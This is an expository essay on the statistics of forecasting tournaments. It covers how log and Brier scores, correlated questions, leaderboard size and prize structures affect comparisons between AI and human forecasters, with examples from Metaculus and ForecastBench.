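Because the log score puts so much weight on rare events, it can also rank forecasters wrongly when none of those events happen. Suppose there are 30 independent questions, each with a true probability of 2%, and one forecaster says 2% on all of them while another says 0.1%. The second forecaster scores worse by 4.1 Metaculus points per question on average, a huge gap by the standards of expert contests. But the second forecaster still beats the first if none of the events happens, which has a probability of 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

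If one event happens, she loses 300 points on that question, while she gains less than 2 points on each of the others. She would need about 156 further questions without an event to make up the loss, so the ranking depends almost entirely on whether a single event happens. The same forecaster wins on this list under the Brier score, but on a mixed list the miss would matter much less. She loses 0.038 in Brier score on the miss, which is less than the difference between two forecasters who say 50% and 55% on an ordinary even-odds question. In log score, her loss on the miss is about 30 times the difference on that ordinary question.

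Metaculus limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which prevents infinite losses, but a bot that forecasts 0.1% when the Pros forecast 50% still loses 621 points if the event happens. In a 99-question contest like the one in spring 2026, that loss lowers the bot's average by 6.3 points per question, which is more than the confidence interval's margin of about 3.6 points on either side.

The choice of limits is a matter of judgement. Raising the limit from 0.1% to 1% changes the worst possible log score on a question from −6.9 to −4.6, which can change a ranking. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) looks for signs of skill in forecasters' written reasoning, using data from the public site Good Judgment Open, where forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% are fairly common. The study used the Brier score; the log score would have required adjusting those forecasts.

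A single miss can decide which forecaster finishes ahead, but it will rarely produce a significant result. It raises the standard error about as much as it moves the average difference in scores, so when one miss dominates, that average is only about one standard error from zero. The larger problem is that the miss can hide a real advantage built up over all the other questions.

The t-test can also fail in the opposite direction. If none of the 30 events happens, the score difference is the same on every question, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and the overconfident forecaster's lead appears certain. If the forecasts varied a little from question to question, the standard deviation would be tiny and the false result nearly as strong. Both scores have this problem when all the questions are about rare events. On a mixed list, the Brier score largely avoids it because nearly all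 the variance in Brier score differences comes from the even-odds questions.

### Ten thousand earthquake forecasts

Earthquake researchers forecast far rarer events than most tournaments do. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares a betting-style score that the field had been using with the Brier and log scores. It shows that the betting score is improper when used to rank more than two forecasts or to measure them against a reference forecast.

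Their basic set-up has 10,000 independent map cells, each of which either has an earthquake in the forecast period or doesn't. One forecast gives every cell a 0.1% chance and the other gives a third of that. To avoid the bell-curve approximation, they calculated an exact 95% confidence interval for the earthquake rate from the number of cells with an earthquake, and converted it into an interval for the gap. A forecast wins only if that interval excludes zero. They then worked out how often this would happen if one forecast or the other were true:

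| True chance per cell | Score | No significant winner | Right forecast wins | Wrong forecast wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 85% | 15% | 0.00% |
| 0.033% | Log | 85% | 15% | 0.00% |

Even 10,000 questions are usually too few to pick a winner, although one of the forecasts is exactly right and they differ by a factor of three. This is because so few events occur, about ten on average if the higher forecast is right and about three if the lower one is.

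The log score has the advantage in the upper half of the table because it favors the higher forecast if at least 12 cells have an earthquake, while the Brier score requires at least 13. The two forecasts tie at about 6.1 active cells under the log score and 6.7 under the Brier score. The exact interval for 12 observed cells starts at about 6.2, which is above the log score's break-even point but below the Brier score's. A lower break-even point should also make it harder for the lower forecast to win. The counts are too coarse to show this with 10,000 cells, but with 20,000 cells Serafini and colleagues found that the log score produces a verdict less often than the Brier score when the lower forecast is true.

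They also ran a more realistic simulation, with 8,993 cells whose true probabilities came from a published five-year forecast for Italy. The rival forecast was the truth multiplied by a constant. They had to use bell-curve confidence intervals, which they checked by simulating 10,000 sets of outcomes. The 95% intervals for the log score contained the true gap between 88% and 96% of the time. The intervals for the Brier score, which they concluded were unreliable, were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide.

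This goes against the usual worry that the normal approximation fails for the log score in particular. When the rival forecast is a constant multiple of the truth, each earthquake changes the total log-score difference by nearly the same amount, whichever cell it hits. The change in the Brier difference is proportional to the cell's probability, so a few high-risk cells dominate. In a tournament where forecasts include probabilities of every size and some misses are much worse than others, the log score could easily have the less reliable intervals.

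### When the scores name different winners

So far the same forecaster has been better under both scores, but that is guaranteed only if one of the forecasters always gives the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 90% on every question, and one forecaster always says 97% while the other always says 81%. Their errors are 7 and 9 percentage points, so the forecaster who says 97% has the better expected Brier score, by 0.0032. The forecaster who says 81% has the better expected log score, by 0.022.

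More questions will not end the disagreement between the two scores, because the true rate lies between their break-even rates, which are 89% for the Brier score and 91.1% for the log score. After 10,000 such questions, there is roughly an 87% chance that the two scores show different forecasters as significant winners.

Machete (2011) proves in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that the two scores can rank a pair of forecasts differently whenever the true probability isn't 50% and the forecasts' errors lie on opposite sides of it. The Brier score penalizes overstating and understating a probability by the same amount equally. The log score penalizes the less certain forecast less, so if the errors are close enough in size, that forecast gets the better log score even when its error is larger.

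The Brier and log scores can disagree sharply about forecasts of rare events. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event with a true probability of 10%, for which one forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. The forecaster who says 0% has the better expected Brier score, by 0.0125. Jewson calls that forecast a disaster and wants meteorologists to replace the Brier score with the likelihood, which ranks forecasters in the same order as the log score when questions are independent. The likelihood favours the 25% forecast only in samples where the event happens at least once, not in every sample as Jewson says. Over ten questions, there is a 35% chance that the event never happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0% gets a perfect score.

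Whether the intuition behind his example is right depends on how people use the forecasts. The earlier decision-maker had to choose whether to buy protection, with all prices equally likely, so the average loss from an error was half its square, and the 0% forecast is the better one for that person. The log score corresponds to giving decisions at a price t a weight of 1/(t(1−t)), so a price near 1% counts about 25 times as much as one near 50%. This suits someone who mostly decides whether to guard against unlikely disasters. Serafini and colleagues similarly suggest the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence may put lives at risk.

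According to *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026), all proper scores rank two forecasters the same way if each forecast is correct given what its forecaster knows, and one forecaster knows everything the other does. Weather forecasts made one and two days ahead nearly meet these conditions. An AI system and a panel of experts don't, because each will have read things the other missed and will misjudge some of the evidence.

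For such contests, *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends choosing the score before anyone looks at the data and telling the competitors the choice. Otherwise, organisers who see that the machine leads in Brier score but trails in log score can decide who wins by choosing between the two.

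## Questions that depend on the same event

Suppose a tournament asks ten questions about oil prices, shipping and sanctions, and all ten depend on whether one war ends by June. The war has a 50% chance of ending by then. Each question has an 80% chance of resolving Yes if the war ends and a 20% chance if it continues, so the true probability of Yes is 50% for every question. The machine correctly forecasts 50% on all ten. The human puts the chance of the war ending at two in three, which implies a 60% chance of Yes for each question, and so forecasts 60% on all ten.

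The machine's expected Brier score is better by 0.01 per question, the same gap as in the coin contest. But the ten results now tend to favor the same forecaster. If the war ends, the human leads by an average of 0.05 per question, and if it continues, the machine leads by 0.07. With 100 questions that all depend on this war, the human finishes ahead about half the time, compared with about 13% in the coin contest, and increasing the number to a thousand wouldn't improve the machine's chances.

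Real tournaments include questions that depend on the same event. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon. The events that move that price also affect the answers to questions about inflation, shipping and foreign policy.

### When linked outcomes matter

The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be above their averages at the same time. As before, the Brier score difference on a question is d = 2(p−q)(Y−m), and only the outcome Y is random. For two questions, the covariance is therefore

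Cov(d₁, d₂) = 4(q₁−p₁)(q₂−p₂)Cov(Y₁, Y₂).

The covariance between the score differences on two questions is zero if the forecasters give the same probability on either question, however closely the outcomes are linked. The dependence among fifty questions about the same war therefore doesn't make the comparison less reliable if the machine and the human give the same probability on 49 of them. This also holds for the log score, where the covariance depends on differences in log odds instead of differences in probability.

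If they disagree on both questions, the direction of each disagreement affects whether the score differences are positively or negatively correlated. In the war example, the outcomes have a covariance of 0.09 and the score differences have a covariance of 0.0036. Each score difference has a variance of 0.01, so their correlation is 0.36, the same as that of the outcomes. The variance of the machine's total lead over ten questions is 0.424, compared with 0.1 if the questions were independent.

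Now suppose the human says 60% on five of the questions and 40% on the other five. The war's outcome then helps him on one half as much as it hurts him on the other, so the machine's expected lead over the ten questions is 0.10 either way. The variance of the total falls to 0.064, less than with independent questions.

Rewording a question can't produce this cancellation. If a question asks whether oil will stay expensive instead of whether it will become cheap, both the human's disagreement and the link between the outcomes change sign, so the covariance stays the same. A human who is too hopeful about peace adds noise however the organisers phrase the questions. Cancellation requires a different kind of mistake, such as judging the war correctly but overestimating both the chance that oil will get cheaper and the chance that sanctions will last.

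Disagreements in a real contest can run mostly in one direction. Metaculus compared its Pros with the bot pgodzinai in the last quarter of 2024 and listed the five questions on which the bot lost most and the five on which it gained most. The bot's forecast was lower than the Pros' on all ten. The questions included Miami's temperature, whooping cough in New Zealand and Nvidia's market value, so most of the direct links between them are probably weak. But anything that made Yes outcomes more common would have hurt the bot on all ten.

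Pgodzinai also forecast related questions in batches to keep its answers consistent. This probably improves the forecasts, but it can also make their errors correlated. A forecaster who reasons consistently from a wrong view of the war will err in the same direction on every question that depends on it, while an inconsistent forecaster's errors partly cancel.

### The effective number of questions

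Suppose a contest has n questions in groups of m, and score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ. Each has variance σ². The total for one group then has a variance of mσ² + m(m−1)ρσ², so the variance of the average over the whole contest is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the links increase the variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of questions, which is how many independent questions would carry as much information. The design effect also multiplies the number of questions needed for 80% power.

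For 300 questions in 30 groups of 10 with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the effective number of questions is about 81. A much weaker correlation can reduce the effective number more if all the questions share it. With a correlation of 0.02 between every pair of the 300 questions, the design effect is 6.98 and the effective number is about 43.

| Questions | Groups of 10, correlation 0.3 | All linked, correlation 0.02 | 0.3 within groups, 0.02 between them |
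|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 34 | 18 |
| 300 | 81 | 43 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 270 | 48 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 2,700 | 49.8 | 49.1 |

Ignoring the links between questions produces far too many significant results. If two forecasters are equally good in the long run, an ordinary paired t-test on the 300 questions should show a significant difference only 5% of the time. It shows one about 31% of the time when the questions are linked in groups of ten, and about 46% of the time when all of them share the weak link.

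### Why more questions from the same period stop helping

If the score differences on every pair of n questions have correlation ρ, the effective number of questions is n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. For ρ = 0.02, the limit is 50. A correlation of 0.02 can come from a shared shock that accounts for 2% of the variance of each score difference. Averaging over more questions removes the other 98%, but the shock moves every score difference by the same amount, so it stays in the average.

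In the war example, each score difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. A shared shock with 2% of that variance has a standard deviation of 0.014, which is larger than the gap of 0.01 the contest is meant to detect. Even with unlimited questions from one period, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.04. A gap that large would arise if the true probability were 50% and the machine forecast 50% while the human forecast 30% or 70%.

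A new period helps because it brings a new shock. For T periods with n questions each and independent shocks, the variance of the average is

σ²[ρ/T + (1−ρ)/(nT)],

and only T reduces the first term. If the organisers spread 300 questions over ten periods of 30, the effective number rises from 43 to 190. Detecting a gap of 0.01 at even odds takes 785 independent questions, so with ρ = 0.02 it takes at least 16 periods, no matter how many questions each one has.

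In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) use an extreme case to show how contestants can improve their chance of winning by betting on one shared event. A hidden fair coin decides whether every later flip has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. One forecaster always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and a third always says 1/2, the best forecast for someone who can't see the hidden coin. The forecaster who guessed the hidden coin correctly averages a log score of −0.64 per flip, the third forecaster averages −0.69, and the one who guessed wrong averages −0.87.

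Over many hidden coins, the third forecaster is better than either of the others by 0.059 per flip, but in any single long contest one of them will almost certainly beat her. The correlation between flips is 1/9, so one hidden coin provides at most nine effective questions, however many times it is flipped. The sample-size formula requires about 270, so it would take about 30 hidden coins to show reliably that she is better than either one of the others.

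The 2024 US presidential election was one such shock. Paleka and colleagues consider forecasts made in September 2024 on questions such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025. They point out that spreading out the resolution dates is not enough, because questions that resolve in spring and autumn 2025 can still both depend on the election result if the forecasts were made before it. The forecast dates must also differ, so that only one set of forecasts is made before the result is known.

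The ceiling matters more for computer-generated question lists, because they can be very long. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) produced 1,499 questions, all meant to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. They include 121 on diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 on Iran's nuclear programme. If the score differences between two forecasters had a correlation of 0.02 between questions, the list would contain 48 effective questions. If the correlation were 0.002, it would contain about 375, and nobody could tell which correlation applied by reading the questions.

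Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score of the models tested in all 10,000 of the random resamples that Bosse and colleagues drew from this list. This is strong evidence about that list in that quarter, but resampling it can't show how much the ranking would change in another quarter.

The ceiling depends on the shock favouring the same forecaster across most of the list. If the shock helps the machine on half the questions and the human equally on the other half, the effects cancel, as in the war example with forecasts of 60% and 40%. A general difference in outlook is therefore more worrying than scattered disagreements. If one forecaster gives higher probabilities of change than the other on nearly every question, an unusually eventful quarter will favour that forecaster on nearly all of them.

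### One question asked many times

Forecasters often answer the same question more than once. If the machine's forecast is 50% and the human's is 60% every day for a month, there are 30 pairs of forecasts but only one outcome. The score differences have a correlation of 1, so the 30 pairs count as a single question. The pairs carry somewhat more information if the forecasts change as news arrives, but always far less than 30 independent questions would.

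The same applies when a benchmark asks about one data series at several horizons. *ForecastBench* (2024) compares language models with superforecasters on 200 standard questions, some of which ask for separate forecasts 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, so its main comparison has 498 scored forecasts. The number of independent questions that four horizons count as depends on the series. Suppose the series moves at random with no trend, each question asks whether it will be higher than it is today, and the human forecast is too high by the same amount at every horizon. The score differences then have a correlation of 0.13 between 7 and 180 days, and 0.5 between 90 and 180 days. The average across all pairs is 0.30, so the four forecasts count as about 2.1 independent questions.

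Questions about different series can also depend on the same event. Half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulate come from a database of armed conflict and follow two templates, which ask whether a type of violent event will become more frequent in a given country. Another 509 ask whether a stock will be higher on one date than on another, and 52 ask the same about the temperature at French weather stations. A fall in the stock market or a cold week in France could decide many of these questions at once.

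A language model's answers to a question vary between runs, even when it has the same information. Averaging the answers removes some of that variation, but not the luck in the outcome. Treating five answers to one question as five questions therefore makes the standard error too small.

### How strong the links are

Miller measured how much linked questions increase the standard error in tests of Anthropic's language models. His results show how large the correction can be, although the tests have fixed answers and the results are for single models' scores rather than score differences. One test translates 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages, making 2,500 questions. Allowing for the correlation between versions of the same problem makes the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the test is only as precise as one with about 700 independent questions. This implies a correlation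 of about 0.28 between versions, close to the 0.3 assumed above. The standard error triples for a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, but increases by only 10% for another reading test.

*Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) compares growth forecasts by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. The comparison covers 551 forecasts from each organisation, but the differences between their errors were clearly not independent across countries. The largest shared pattern in the absolute errors changed sharply around the financial crisis. For 13 of the countries, the OECD did systematically better in 2008 and the IMF did better during the recovery. In those countries, an analyst who had only the 2008 forecasts could easily have mistaken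 the effect of the crisis for a difference in skill.

Over the whole period, neither organisation was significantly better, whether or not the test allowed for shared shocks. Allowing for them changed the results little, probably in part because the pattern was reversed for the other 16 countries. In simulations where a shock did affect the overall comparison, tests that allowed only for local links between countries found false differences far too often. Adding more countries or years did not fix this.

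### Grouped standard errors, resampling and weights

Economists have had tests for dependent forecasts for decades. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed tests of whether two forecasters are equally accurate that remain valid when forecast errors are correlated over time. For a tournament, the most direct extension is to calculate the standard error from groups of related questions. Miller gives a formula for paired comparisons, which is equivalent to

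variance of the average = (1/n²) × the sum over groups of [the sum within the group of (d − average d)]².

The standard error is larger when the score differences in a group are all above average or all below it, because their deviations from the average add up instead of cancelling. The analyst doesn't need to know ρ or assume it is the same everywhere, and the groups can be of different sizes.

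The method needs a fair number of groups. If all the questions are in one group, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. The method therefore can't account for a shock that affects the whole period unless the contest covers several periods. With five groups, a lead should be about 2.8 standard errors, rather than 1.96, to count as significant in a t-test, and even then the estimated standard error is unreliable.

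*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that standard confidence intervals for grouped questions can fail in small tests. It proposes a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups, but the model is for answers marked right or wrong. A forecasting contest compares scores, so it would need a version that models score differences.

Another option is to resample whole groups. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) has five forecasts for every question and keeps them together when it resamples. This avoids counting repeated answers as extra questions. But like the method in *AIA Forecaster*, it still draws questions one at a time, as if their outcomes were independent. To allow for the war in the opening example, the analyst would have to resample all ten questions as one group. Resampling by event has the same weakness as grouped standard errors, because a handful of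 events provides little evidence about events that didn't happen in that period.

Metaculus instead gives linked questions less weight. One example is a set of 15 questions about which countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox before 2025. Many would resolve Yes if the disease spread, and most would resolve No if it didn't. Metaculus gives each question in a group of N logically related ones a weight of log₂(N+1)/(N+1), so three questions count as 1.5, six as 2.4 and 64 as about six. When it repeats a question, the second version has a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, so four versions count as 2.08. This is almost the same as the count for the four horizons of the random series, although Metaculus chose these weights partly because bots can copy earlier forecasts.

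A group of three questions that counts as 1.5 has a design effect of 2, which implies a correlation of 0.5. The implied correlation is 0.30 for a group of six and 0.16 for a group of 64. Metaculus calculates the standard error using the sum of the weights as the number of questions, which is correct if each weight is 1 divided by the group's design effect. In the last quarter of 2024, 122 questions counted as 96, and the bot's average score relative to the Pros was −8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.8 to 1.

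However, no single set of weights can be right for every pair of forecasters, because the covariance depends on where the two disagree. The mpox questions might count as nearly 15 questions for one pair and two for another. Weights also change the rankings. When Metaculus applied them to a partial leaderboard from September 2024, one bot rose from 13th to 6th because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as only 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th despite answering more than 100 questions. The weights should therefore be fixed in advance, like the choice of score. Metaculus planned to assign them when it launched each question.

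### Deciding what counts as one event

All of these remedies require someone to decide which questions belong together, and Metaculus says reasonable people may disagree about this. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* for 2025 describes choosing the Pros' questions by hand to cover different themes and avoid correlated outcomes. This probably removes the obvious links, but a question about oil prices may depend on a war, a decision by oil producers and a recession, each of which also affects different questions on the list.

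Sorting questions by topic is only a rough substitute for grouping them by the events they depend on. Bosse and colleagues sorted theirs into 12 topics and had a language model rate random pairs from the same topic. It judged 70% of the pairs completely different and only 2% quite similar. That is good evidence that near-duplicates are rare, but two questions can concern different things and still depend on the same event. In their list, a US government shutdown could affect questions about national parks and the release of official statistics. A shutdown also halted data collection for one of the 100 questions that a human expert checked, so that question had to be thrown out. Measles cases and fentanyl seizures, by contrast, appear under the same topic but probably have little to do with each other.

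Links between questions also depend on when people make their forecasts. Once everyone knows that the war has ended, uncertainty about its end no longer connects the questions about oil and sanctions, although other uncertainties still might. Questions on the same subject can therefore belong in one group in January and in separate groups in April.

If the groups are too small, the standard error misses some of the correlation between questions, but if they are too large, there may be too few groups to estimate it. A sensible compromise is to fix several groupings before any questions resolve, such as by event, by region and by month, and to trust a lead only if it is significant under all of them. Even this can fail when all the questions come from a single period. Suppose the 300 questions have a correlation of 0.3 within their groups of ten and 0.02 between groups. An analyst who identifies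 every group correctly will still get 95% confidence intervals that contain the true gap only about 77% of the time, because the shock shared by the whole period doesn't show up in the differences between groups.

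## Why the top of a leaderboard is weak evidence of the best forecaster

The comparisons so far have been between two forecasters chosen in advance. But AI forecasters mostly make the news through leaderboards, where hundreds of people and bots answer the same questions and attention goes to whoever finishes first. In a field that large, someone is bound to be very lucky, so the winner's lead is much weaker evidence of skill than the same lead between two forecasters chosen in advance.

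Suppose 500 entrants are equally skilled, and the luck in each one's average score is independent and follows a bell curve. On average, the leader's score will be about 3.0 standard errors better than the field's mean. A lead that large would look convincing in a comparison of two forecasters, but here it comes from luck alone. The leader's expected margin over the mean is 1.5 standard errors among 10 equal entrants and 2.5 among 100.

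A forecaster who really is better than the rest will usually not win either. If her true lead over each of 99 equal rivals is one standard error, she finishes ahead of any particular rival 76% of the time, but wins the tournament only about 8% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other leads and fields:

| True lead over every rival | Beats one particular rival | Wins a field of 10 | Wins a field of 100 | Wins a field of 500 |
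|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 standard error | 76% | 34% | 8% | 3% |
| 2 standard errors | 92% | 68% | 32% | 17% |
| 3 standard errors | 98% | 90% | 68% | 49% |

To have an 80% chance of finishing first among 100 forecasters, the best forecaster needs a true lead of 3.4 standard errors, compared with 1.2 for an 80% chance of beating one rival. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, finishing first takes about eight times as many questions as beating one rival. The number of questions grows slowly with the size of the field, so a field of 10,000 needs a little less than twice as many as a field of 100.

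Luck that all entrants share doesn't affect their order. If half the variance in everyone's score is shared, the leader of 500 equal entrants stands 2.1 standard errors above the mean instead of 3.0. Bots built on the same language model probably share much of their luck, so a hundred of them are less likely to produce an extreme result by chance than a hundred people working alone.

### Aldous's tournament paradox

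The winner may not even be one of the better forecasters, as Aldous (2021) shows by simulation in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. His tournaments have 100 questions, ten at each true probability of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A contestant with an error of 10 percentage points forecasts 10 points above or below the true probability, at random and independently on each question. Forecasts are cut off at 0% and 100%.

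When he compares two contestants at a time, the better forecaster usually wins. A perfect forecaster beats one with an error of 10 points in 87% of tournaments, and a forecaster with an error of 10 points beats one with an error of 15 in 78%.

He then enters 300 contestants whose errors are spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner is most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, with an error of about 10 points. The most accurate contestants never win.

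Suppose 100 questions each have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25, whatever happens. A rival who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 0.26, with a standard error of 0.01, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 14% of the time. (Aldous's standard error is slightly lower because his calculation uses 0.6 × 0.4 instead of 0.5 × 0.5.) Against 99 such rivals, the perfect forecaster can expect about 13 to finish ahead of her by luck, and the chance that none of them does is less than one in a million.

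On even-odds questions, a contestant whose forecasts are off by e has an expected score e² worse than the perfect forecaster's, and the standard error of that gap over n questions is e/√n. If his luck is three standard errors better than average, he beats the perfect forecaster by 3e/√n − e². That lead is largest when e = 3/(2√n), which is 15 percentage points for 100 questions. The same reasoning with Aldous's mix of probabilities gives about 12 points, close to the winners' errors in his simulation. The winner's likely error falls to 5 points with 900 even-odds questions and 1.5 points with 10,000. Longer tournaments therefore produce more accurate winners, but halving the winner's likely error takes four times as many questions.

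The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. Aldous also tried fields whose errors run from 5 to 35 points, from 10 to 40 and from 15 to 45. In those fields the more accurate contestants soon become the most likely to win, although the very best still win less often than one might guess. When nobody is close to perfect, the best contestants no longer give nearly identical forecasts, so each has a separate chance of being lucky. Additional errors also raise the expected Brier score more, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. Going from 0 to 5 points adds 0.0025 to the expected score, while going from 15 to 20 adds 0.0175.

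The most accurate contestant's chance of winning also depends on whether contestants err in the same direction. If they all overestimate every probability, her chance is comparatively good, because she benefits whenever fewer events happen than expected. If half overestimate and half underestimate, one of the most accurate contestants tends to win when events happen about as often as expected. Otherwise, some of the more biased contestants do better.

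Aldous considers the assumption that contestants make independent errors a more serious weakness of his simulation than the absence of a common bias. Real forecasters read much the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts cover fewer of the possible sets near the truth, and a weaker forecaster is less likely to finish first by luck. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates the problem for real tournaments, but by an unknown amount, because nobody knows how far the best forecasters are from the true probabilities. If the best AI systems and the best people are both getting close to those probabilities, first place will become weaker evidence of who is best.

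### Why prizes for winning reward exaggeration

Aldous also notes that a contestant who cares only about winning shouldn't forecast honestly. In the even-odds tournament, the perfect forecaster had less than a one-in-a-million chance of coming first against 99 rivals whose forecasts were each off by 10 percentage points. If she had moved each of her own forecasts 10 points up or down at random, she would have had the same 1% chance as everyone else.

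The incentive to exaggerate is even stronger near the end of a tournament. Suppose one question is left, its true probability is 60%, and the leader will forecast 60%. A contestant who trails by 0.10 in total Brier score cannot catch up by giving the same honest forecast. If she forecasts 100% and the event happens, she scores 0 and the leader scores 0.16, so she wins. Exaggerating raises her chance of winning from zero to 60%, but worsens her expected Brier score on the question by 0.16.

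Prizes can encourage risk-taking even when they don't go only to the winner. In one of its bot tournaments, Metaculus paid prizes in proportion to the square of each bot's total score. The winner earned $4,477 for 3,833 points, while the bot in tenth place earned $1,326 for 2,087 points, less than a third of the money for more than half the points. The expected square of a score equals the square of its average plus its variance, so a bot maker can gain by adding variance. A bot that expects 2,000 points with a standard deviation of 600 has an expected square of 4.36 million. If a gamble lowers the average to 1,900 but raises the standard deviation to 1,000, the expected square rises to 4.61 million.

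Aldous points to research by Witkowski and colleagues on scoring schemes that reward honest forecasts. A lottery can pick a single winner without rewarding exaggeration. For each question, one of the N entrants is drawn to receive a point, and an entrant's chance of being drawn is 1/N × (1 + the others' average Brier score − her own). If the questions are independent, every point improves her chance of finishing with the most, so she should maximise her chance on each question. Because the Brier score is proper, she does this by forecasting honestly.

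However, the lottery adds a lot of luck. Suppose the best of 100 entrants is better than each of the others by 0.01 in Brier score, and the independent luck in each entrant's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 per question. If everyone reports honestly, ranking them by average score gives her an 80% chance of winning after about 1,200 questions. The lottery needs about 12 million questions to give her the same chance. The number of questions the lottery needs also grows in proportion to the number of entrants, while ranking by average score needs only slightly more as the field grows.

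A contest that pays in proportion to a proper score avoids most of the problem without a lottery, because finishing first earns no bonus beyond the payment for the score. Hindustan Times reports that the human entrants in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup shared $5,000 in this way. According to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026), bots may enter the Cup for comparison with people but cannot win money. For a company that sells forecasts, the main reward is publicity, most of which goes to the winner.

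### The Metaculus Cup of summer 2026

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in that Cup, and humans came third and fourth. It was the first Cup that an AI had won, and Hindustan Times reported hundreds of entrants. Astral Codex Ten cites the Cup as one of two examples for its claim that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans.

Most of the 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup were probably hardly competing, as in the spring Cup. According to Metaculus, only 51 of them had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. If about 50 entrants are seriously competing and all are equally good, luck alone can be expected to put the leader about 2.2 standard errors ahead of the average, compared with 3.0 in a field of 500.

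Each Metaculus Cup season also has few questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an article on the Astral Codex Ten blog, puts the number at about fifty. In its launch announcement, *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live*, Metaculus promised an average of four new questions a week over a four-month season, which would make slightly more. If the score difference between two Cup entrants varies about as much as it did between Metaculus's Pros and bots in spring 2026, the smallest detectable gap over 50 questions is about 7 points per question. When the true probability is 50%, a forecaster who is off by 18 percentage points scores about that much worse, on average, than one who gives 50%. A Cup season can therefore separate a good forecaster from a poor one, but it can't show that the winner is better than the third-place finisher.

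The Cup averages scores over the time a question is open, so entrants gain by forecasting early and updating whenever news arrives. A bot can do that every day. This is useful to a client who wants up-to-date forecasts, but a human may finish lower because of a week's holiday rather than worse judgement.

Like a single win, three AI systems in the top five could be due to luck. How likely that is depends on the share of serious entrants that were AI systems. If all entrants were equally good and their luck were independent, three or more AI systems would place in the top five in less than 1% of Cups if a tenth of the serious entrants were AI systems, in about 10% if a quarter were, and in half if half were. Bots that rely on similar language models and read similar news also tend to do well or badly together, which makes several high places by luck more likely.

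Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His bot was also leading a separate Metaculus tournament for AI systems at the time. If the two contests have few questions in common, its lead in the second is better evidence of skill than its winning margin in the first. Preseen's bot came third in the spring Cup, behind two humans, and then missed the top five in summer. It may have been lucky in spring or unlucky in summer, or its rivals may have improved.

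The summer result makes it implausible that AI systems are still far behind the people who enter the Cup. But it doesn't show that the systems are better than those people, let alone the best forecasters in the world, many of whom may not have entered.

### 527 tests against the market price

Leaderboards can mislead even when they include confidence intervals. If an entry is exactly as good as the market, the two-sided 95% interval for the difference between their scores will fall entirely on the entry's side of zero 2.5% of the time. Among 527 such entries, about 13 will appear to beat the market.

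*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum author, compares 527 entries with the market on ForecastBench's market questions, for which the benchmark supplies a recent market price. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August 2026. Dominus calculated the difference between each entry's Brier score and the market's, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to get confidence intervals. Only two entries had a 95% interval entirely better than the market's score. An AI system called Cassi beat the market by 0.022 (interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the median of a group of superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (interval 0.002 to 0.035).

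Chance alone would produce about two entries that appear to beat the market. By the same test, 437 entries were significantly worse than the market. If the other 90 were all exactly as good as the market, about 2.2 of them would appear to beat it.

Dominus corrected for the 527 tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limited the expected share of false positives among accepted results to 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts everything up to the last one that is no greater than its position in the list × 0.05/527. If only one entry stands out, its p-value must be below about 0.0001. Cassi's was 0.004, which would have passed only if at least 43 entries had done that well. After the correction, no entry was significantly better than the market, and 442 were significantly worse.

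That result depends on correcting for wins and losses separately. If Dominus had corrected for them together, the 442 clear losers would have raised the p-value threshold to about 0.04, and Cassi and the superforecasters would both have passed, even with their p-values doubled for a two-sided test. But correcting separately makes more sense, because finding hundreds of clear losers shouldn't make us more confident in an apparent winner.

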